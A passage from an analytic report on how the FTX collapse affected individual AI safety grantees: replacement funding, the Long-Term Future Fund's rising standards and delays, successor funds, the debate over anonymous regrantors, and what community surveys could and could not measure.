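If each person had received $15,000, enough for three months at the $5,000 a month that Murphy's Future Fund grant paid, the total would have supported about 50 people. At $40,000 each, close to a six-month stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund, it would have supported about 19. These amounts are only illustrations. A few large grants would have greatly reduced the number of recipients. One grant of $175,000, the size of the law graduate's, would have used nearly a quarter of the money.

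A career-transition grant normally supports someone while they move to a new job or field, so these grants probably gave people time to find other work rather than paying them to finish their Future Fund projects. The imaginary researcher might have had rent covered for a few months of job applications, but had to end the research project. However, the Future Fund had listed Kwa's and Peng's research under talent development and career transitions, so some recipients of career-transition grants may have carried on with similar work.

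No recipient appears to have published an account of these grants. Five months after the call for applications, a reader asked whether it had led to any grants.

Readers of Karnofsky's November announcement had disagreed about how much help to give. One suggested three-month exit grants for people whose projects fell below the new standard. This reader thought that some of the projects might never find another funder, so funding them for a year or more would be a poor use of money. Another pointed out that only the money was gone, while the people, the ideas and the assessments of them remained, so each dollar spent on the best projects should do an unusual amount of good. This reader suggested asking the Future Fund's former team which grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those.

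The disagreement depends partly on how long the shortage would last. Letting a researcher leave may lose more than it saves if the funder expects to have enough money for the project again in a year. But if the money isn't coming back, it is kinder to give the researcher three months' notice than to keep their hopes up for a year. Open Philanthropy's career-transition grants look more like the first reader's proposal, though there is no evidence that the proposal prompted them.

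Smaller sums were available elsewhere, including emergency grants of under $10,000 from the nonprofit Nonlinear. The Long-Term Future Fund was still the main alternative for someone who wanted to continue independent alignment research.

### The Long-Term Future Fund gets busier and poorer

The Long-Term Future Fund was already growing quickly before FTX failed. It received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. The table compares their report with the next one, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The monthly figures and average grants are calculated from the totals.

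| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Share accepted, leaving out those rejected at first glance | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant paid | $37,000 | $38,000 |

An applicant's chances roughly halved, while the average grant size hardly changed. Chances fell partly because the fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 in response to there being less money for this kind of work. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. An increase in spam applications probably also lowered the acceptance rate, so a serious applicant's chances may have fallen less than the table suggests.

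The worst shortage came several months after the collapse. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870.53 in reserves and was spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard. Zhang and colleagues report that the standard was highest around September 2023 and had returned to its early 2023 level by spring 2024.

Neither report gives the number of applicants who had lost Future Fund money. Those applicants probably account for some of the increase in early 2023, but applications had nearly doubled the year before without that cause, and ChatGPT was also drawing more people to AI safety then.

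Stipends looked smaller after the collapse. Bergal and colleagues list ten grants decided between January and October 2022 that each funded one person for six months of AI-related research or study. The median grant was about $43,500. The median for the ten similar grants decided between December 2022 and April 2023 was about $27,500.

Differences in experience and living costs could explain much of the fall, so the fund did not necessarily cut everyone's pay. Two of the later ten still received $50,000, while the smallest grant, $6,000, went to someone who planned to start a group in Buenos Aires. The researcher Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, according to Zhang and colleagues.

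The fund's managers often started from about 70% of what they thought a person could earn in a similar industry job. Someone who could earn $120,000 a year would get about $42,000 for six months. But Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. By his estimate, the $42,000 would be equivalent to a six-month salary of about $30,000 to $35,000.

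After FTX failed, Habryka wondered whether the fund should pay much lower stipends. It would lose some talented applicants but would cope better with another sudden loss of funding. He was undecided, partly because growing public concern about AI might bring in new donors.

### Accepted, delayed or refused

The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, so if the imaginary researcher applied on 20 November, they could have expected an answer by about 19 December. But half of applicants waited longer, and in 2023 the fund's chair put the average wait across all years at 54 days. An average so far above the median suggests that some people waited many months.

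Most of the fund's managers had other jobs and spent only a few hours a week on it. The chair wrote that the collapse had brought more applications and harder decisions, and that its aftermath had overwhelmed at least one manager. She apologised to applicants and changed the application form to warn them that the fund might miss their deadlines.

Several applicants complained publicly. One who applied at the end of April 2023 had emailed twice over four months without receiving a decision or an explanation, and others described similar waits. A small AI safety organisation ran out of money while waiting and closed. Its leader learned only afterwards that the fund was short of money. Other applicants then contacted the leader, who wrote that some were past grantees who had stopped applying and given up their work, or left the community.

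None of these people said they had lost a Future Fund grant, but their accounts show what a former grantee would have faced in 2023. Delays could also push someone out of the field even if no funder had rejected them.

Joseph Bloom got $50,000 in February 2023 for six months of independent research on interpretability. The manager who assessed his application encouraged him to apply for jobs at AI safety organisations as well, because he thought people were generally more productive there than on their own. The manager supported the grant partly because he expected strong competition for those jobs. Bloom later received more funding.

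Alexander Turner, an established alignment researcher, won a $220,000 stipend for a year's work in April 2023. The fund had still not paid him when Bergal and colleagues finished their report that summer, and they do not explain the delay. Turner faced no risk of a clawback from FTX, but he was waiting on a fund with about a month's spending in reserve, so his position was much like that of a Future Fund grantee with an approved but unpaid grant.

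Between May 2023 and March 2024 the fund recommended about $6.29 million in grants and paid about $5.36 million. The unpaid 15% may include grants that it paid later or that applicants no longer needed, but other people were presumably waiting to be paid too.

The fund did not accept 666 of the 825 applications it counted in those 11 months, but no independent researcher appears to have written publicly about being refused a replacement for a Future Fund grant.

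### How individuals get money now

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. Caleb Parikh, who led it at the end, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He and the other managers thought they could do more good elsewhere, and other funders had since set up large programmes, including for career transitions. Some grants, including those to individuals, could also be legally complicated for the fund's host charity and took a disproportionate amount of time.

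The host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched a successor at the same time. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates the announcement to 11 August. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund accepts applications from individuals at any time and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Most of the stipends described above would fall in that range.

The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, which should reduce the delays. EA Funds acknowledged that applicants who can't get money in time may have to choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job. It promised quick and reliable answers but declined to set a target until it had evidence that it could meet one. It planned to publish its first quarterly report before the end of the year.

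Giving What We Can, which helps people choose where to donate, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on its evaluation of the old fund because the new one has a different team and scope.

Up to three-quarters of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking scheme that Habryka started. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's main donors. The first round is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, and individuals can apply. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

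Individuals can also approach regrantors at Manifund, a charity that grew out of the prediction site Manifold. Manifund publishes its regrantors' names, so a researcher with no connections can at least find out whom to ask.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, still makes career-transition grants, but staff have described them as one-off by default and sometimes tell independent researchers that a renewal is unlikely. This funding is less secure than some Future Fund grantees had hoped for, but recipients get a clearer warning than those grantees did in 2022.

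### The argument over secret regrantors

The Future Fund's decision to keep its regrantors' names private came up for debate again on 23 November 2026. Nathan Young, a member of the effective altruism community, thought funders might be returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 and asked what had gone wrong the first time in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026).

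Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold who also helped set up Manifund, questioned the secrecy. He respected its purpose, to avoid distorting relationships in the community, but thought it "maybe didn't really work". Young had heard reports of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and at least one story of a regrantor choosing people they found attractive. The reports are second-hand and include no names or numbers, so we can't tell how common this behaviour was.

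If people were performing for regrantors, they must have known or guessed who the regrantors were. Secrecy would then have hidden the names mainly from outsiders, who most needed them. Not knowing the names was a serious disadvantage, since most individuals needed a regrantor to get a small grant.

Publishing regrantors' names could encourage more people to try to impress them, but it would also make grants to friends easier to notice. Public names seem clearly better for an independent researcher without connections, though they do not stop a regrantor from favouring someone for bad reasons. The Future Fund already required regrantors to disclose conflicts of interest, and Young wanted stronger reporting. Chen suggested a court or arbitration service for disputes within AI safety, which might give grantees somewhere to take complaints.

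Chen thought the fund's larger mistakes were failures to act rather than harmful actions. As his main example, Young said Open Philanthropy should have set aside money to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own donors. He now wanted to fund similar investigations of current funders, including Lightcone Commons, and invited journalists to apply.

### If another funder failed

Few of these changes would have saved Kettnaker's or Magnuson's grant. The table covers a grantee whose grant has been approved but not paid when the funder collapses.

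| Change since 2022 | Protection for the grantee |
|---|---|
| Regrantors with public names | None, because the regrantor still doesn't hold the money |
| Faster decisions | Little, unless payment is faster too |
| Public reports on grants | Little, unless they also show the fund's reserves |
| Warnings that grants are one-off | Some, if the grantee plans for the end of the money |
| Several donors sharing a grant | Some, if the other donors can still pay |
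| More funders to apply to | Some, if they still have money for new grants |

Sharing the cost between donors could help the most. For example, if one donor were giving away $10 million through Lightcone Commons and another $5 million, and both wanted to fund a $30,000 stipend, the first would pay $20,000 and the second $10,000. If the second went bankrupt before paying, the researcher might still get $20,000, or four months at $5,000 a month, whereas under the Future Fund the same researcher would have got nothing.

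A clawback would be harder to avoid, because passing stolen money through another charity would not necessarily protect the final recipient, as GiveWell found. Young's proposed investigations might reduce this risk by exposing a fraudulent donor before anyone depended on the money, but they are only a proposal so far.

Having several donors also helps less if they all lose money at once, as FTX and Open Philanthropy did in 2022. Parikh wrote that funders were considering how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Much of that wealth presumably depends on the value of the same few companies. If two donors each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing both would be 1% if the risks were unrelated, but could be close to 10% if a fall in AI share prices would ruin them both.

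## What surveys of the community measured

The cases of Kettnaker, Magnuson and Van Nostrand show how the collapse could affect a person, but not how many people it affected similarly. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, ran a large survey about FTX in December 2022, and some smaller surveys followed.

### The December 2022 survey

Rethink Priorities opened its regular survey of the movement on 31 October, 11 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In December, it added questions about FTX with the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 3,567 people completed the regular survey, and 1,012 of them answered the FTX questions as part of it. Another 300 people, who had already completed the regular survey, answered the FTX questions separately, bringing the total to 1,312.

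The 300 people who came back to answer the FTX questions are probably less typical than the 1,012 who answered them in the regular survey. About 80% of people who saw the questions in the regular survey agreed to answer them, so about 1,260 people probably saw them there. That leaves roughly 2,300 who had finished earlier, and only about 13% of them came back. Those who did may well feel more strongly about the subject, but the published results combine the two groups.

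| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Substantial short-term harm to own mental health | 13% agreed |
| Substantial long-term harm expected | 4% agreed |
| Substantial loss of trust in leaders or public figures | 31% said yes |
| Less likely to associate publicly with effective altruism | 38% agreed |
| Satisfaction with the community, out of 10 | Down 0.54 points |

About 170 people reported short-term harm to their mental health and about 50 expected long-term harm, assuming everyone answered both questions. Many grantees had to answer the long-term question before they knew how things would turn out for them. The survey closed on 1 January 2023, about a month before Kettnaker left Cambridge and the FTX estate asked for repayments.

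The estimated fall in satisfaction relies on memory, because respondents rated their current satisfaction and then recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. A later survey suggests that such memories can be wrong by about as much as the fall itself. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, matched some people's answers across the two surveys. These people's ratings averaged 7.4 after the collapse, but when they recalled their satisfaction at that time a year later, the average was 6.9. The fall is still probably real, because people who took the regular survey after the crisis began also gave lower ratings than those who took it before.

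Satisfaction with the community is a poor measure of lost income. A researcher who lost a stipend might still think well of the community, especially if someone in it helped them find work, and a person with a secure job could be furious about the fraud.

### Groups that reported more harm

Respondents were more likely to report short-term harm to their mental health if they were highly engaged or gave higher priority to long-term causes, such as reducing the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities found no link between people's priorities and the long-term harm they expected. Even among the most engaged, fairly few people reported harm.

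We would expect both patterns if grantees were worse affected, because the Future Fund paid for work on long-term causes and people who live on grants for such work are likely to be highly engaged. But these groups also included many people without grants who had other reasons to be distressed. Some had friends at FTX or worked for organisations that had lost its funding, and others may have felt ashamed of their movement's connection to a fraud.

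People who gave long-term causes higher priority reported more harm to their mental health than others did, even though they were less worried about the movement's leaders, organisations and principles. Disillusionment with the movement therefore seems unlikely to explain their extra distress. Losing a grant could explain it, as could seeing the main new funder of their field disappear. Disillusionment more plausibly explains the distress of highly engaged people, because they were more worried than others about organisations and leaders.

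Sleegers and Moss (2023) note in *EA Survey 2022* that more engaged people tend to give long-term causes higher priority. If engagement makes people more vulnerable to a crisis in the movement, some of the apparent effect of prioritizing those causes could come from engagement.

Other differences have no obvious connection with grants. Men reported less harm than other respondents, and white respondents reported slightly less short-term harm than non-white respondents. Satisfaction fell by similar amounts in all the groups that Rethink Priorities compared, including those most likely to include grantees.

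### How 50 grantees would change the average

None of the FTX questions in the published results covered whether respondents had a Future Fund grant, had lost income or feared a clawback. Respondents could write what they wanted the movement's organisations and leaders to do next, and 411 did. A grantee could have asked for replacement funding there, but that would not show that the person had lost funding.

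Because the survey did not ask about grants, even severe harm to grantees would hardly show in the overall figures. Suppose 50 of the 1,312 respondents were grantees, which would be a good turnout given that the fund had approved only 119 small grants by June 2022. If all 50 reported short-term harm, about 121 of the other 1,262 respondents, or 9.6%, must also have reported it to produce the published figure of 13%. The grantees would therefore have raised the overall figure by only 3.4 percentage points.

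The table repeats the calculation for different rates of harm among the 50 grantees. The published figure would be 13% in every case.

| Grantees reporting harm | Others reporting harm | Change due to grantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 (0%) | 13.5% | −0.5 points |
| 10 of 50 (20%) | 12.7% | +0.3 points |
| 25 of 50 (50%) | 11.5% | +1.5 points |
| 50 of 50 (100%) | 9.6% | +3.4 points |

Even in a random sample of this size, chance could move a figure of 13% by nearly two points in either direction. The figure could therefore easily look the same whether half the grantees surveyed reported harm or none did.

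One extra question would have made it much easier to tell whether the grantees who responded were worse off than other respondents. If 15 of the 50 grantees had reported harm, their rate would have been 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with about 12% for everyone else. Despite the small number of grantees, that would have been reasonable evidence that they were worse off.

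Most respondents probably did not depend on this kind of funding. The demographic results of the *EA Survey 2022* show that just over half of respondents worked full-time and a relatively large number were students. A researcher on a stipend might have chosen either category, so employment status is a poor substitute for a question about grants.

Outsiders cannot pick out the grantees' responses either, because the survey data cannot be made public, as Rethink Priorities' *RP Surveys+* explains. Rethink Priorities staff have run extra analyses on request, but to identify grantees they would have to match respondents' email addresses or names against the fund's records, and respondents might reasonably object to that.

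### Who did not answer

The people worst affected may also have been less likely to take part. Someone struggling to pay rent in December 2022 might have skipped an optional survey, and someone who had given up on the movement might never have seen it. Anger could also have made some people more likely to respond. Rethink Priorities acknowledges both possibilities.

About 82% of men who came across the FTX questions in the regular survey agreed to answer them, compared with 76% of other respondents. Because men reported less harm, this difference probably lowered the overall figure for harm slightly. These percentages cover only people who had already started the survey, not those who never opened it.

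Even in ordinary years, surveys of the effective altruism community cannot draw a random sample of it. In the discussion under *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (Moss and Sleegers, 2022), David Moss explained that this is because nobody knows the community's true make-up. Looking for members in the general population would be impractical. In a survey of 6,000 Americans, about 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and Moss thought that no more than three seemed to have any real engagement with it. At that rate, finding 50 engaged people would take at least 100,000 respondents, and few of those 50 would have had a grant.

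Future Fund grantees would have been much easier to sample, because the fund must have kept records of the people it approved. Someone with access to those records could have contacted all of them, including any who had since left AI safety. Bloomberg tried to contact grantees using the fund's incomplete public list.

The follow-up by Moss and colleagues came closer to measuring departures. Between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, 398 people answered it, and about 17 of them (4.3%) had stopped working on any effective altruism projects. Moss and colleagues did not ask whether these people had lost funding. Some alignment researchers might also not have thought of their work as an effective altruism project.

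Moss and colleagues grouped written complaints about funding into a single category, ranging from how few funders there were to the shortage after FTX. The most engaged respondents were much more likely than others to raise such complaints, but they still mentioned leadership and scandals more often than funding. The category does not distinguish people who had lost a grant from people who disliked how funders made decisions.

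Most people learned of the follow-up survey through an email to earlier respondents who had agreed to hear about further surveys, or through a post on the movement's forum. One reader asked whether the team had tried to account for people who had left the movement, since they were far less likely to see the survey. Moss replied that this was not feasible in a small survey.

Another reader thought the ratings showed that unhappy people had stopped answering the survey. Compared with the year before, fewer people gave ratings of 9 or 10 and more gave ratings of 3 to 5, but almost nobody gave a 1. The reader reasoned that if satisfaction had fallen generally, very low ratings should have increased too, unless the people who would have given them had stopped responding. Moss answered that so few people ever chose the lowest ratings that a sample of 398 could not support this conclusion. It is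 plausible that unhappy people left, but Moss is right that these numbers can't establish how many did.

Sleegers and Moss report that 84.1% of respondents to the 2022 survey thought they would probably still be involved in the movement three years later, and 5.1% thought they probably would not. They warn that these figures may be too optimistic, because people who are about to leave may skip the survey. Finding out who stayed would still require following up with respondents later, since a grantee could have fully intended to stay and then run out of money.

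### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, a group much closer to the independent researchers the Future Fund had supported. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) published the results on 3 May in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* and wrote that the company had launched the survey in April.

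According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company found nearly all respondents by posting on two online forums and collected their answers through a Google form. AE Studio asked about their backgrounds, personalities, moral values and opinions on alignment research. Respondents included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

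About 80% of the sample were receiving some form of funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing that work for more than a year. Many respondents had not been in the field when FTX collapsed, so these figures do not show that alignment researchers had recovered from the collapse. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, since about spring 2022 or earlier. FTX failed about 17 months before the survey, so between 40% and 75% of respondents, or about 50 to 94 people, were already working on alignment at the time.

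AE Studio's incentive for taking part may also have raised the share of respondents with funding. It offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each alignment researcher who had a grant at the time, and made 93 such donations, worth $3,720. Researchers whose money had run out would not have qualified, so they had one less reason to respond.

A commenter expected the respondents to be relatively junior and to place a low value on their time. AE Studio cited the share of respondents who were funded and the range of employers as evidence of a good sample. That is a fair answer for a survey of what working alignment researchers believe, but it does not help measure the effects of the FTX collapse, because a sample of mainly funded researchers leaves out most of the people who failed to find new funding.

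A 2024 survey of alignment researchers still in the field could give the same result whether few or many had left since November 2022. Suppose there were 100 researchers in November 2022 and nobody joined afterwards. If 10 left and 72 of the remaining 90 had funding in 2024, the survey would show that 80% were funded. If 40 left and 48 of the remaining 60 had funding, it would also show 80%, although four times as many people had left.

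AE Studio released its anonymised data, so anyone can compare newer and more experienced researchers, though even the experienced respondents are people who stayed in the field. The company also asked roughly 250 other members of the effective altruism movement whether they thought the FTX crisis reflected deeper problems in it, which measures opinions rather than losses.

### Surveys about income and wellbeing

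No survey published by early December 2026 appears to have measured whether people lost a Future Fund grant, how much income that cost them or whether they changed careers as a result. The surveys of university students, student group organisers and the American public in the months after the collapse were mainly about the movement's reputation.

Users of LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post, reported their incomes in its 2022 census. The *2022 Survey Results* cover 186 people, of whom 32 worked in AI, 21 were self-employed and seven were unemployed. The 115 people who reported an income had a median of $70,000. The results do not compare this with the same people's earlier income or mention lost grants, and probably only a few of the 186 were independent alignment researchers.

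Rethink Wellbeing has run a more recent anonymous survey on mental health and productivity, open to any adult who engages with effective altruism. The organization planned to publish the results in 2026, but they do not appear to be public yet. Because the survey came years after the collapse, even a detailed question about FTX would depend on old memories from people still in touch with the movement.

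Open Philanthropy probably came closest to collecting the missing figures through its application form for affected grantees. It does not appear to have published any totals, and these would cover only people who applied.
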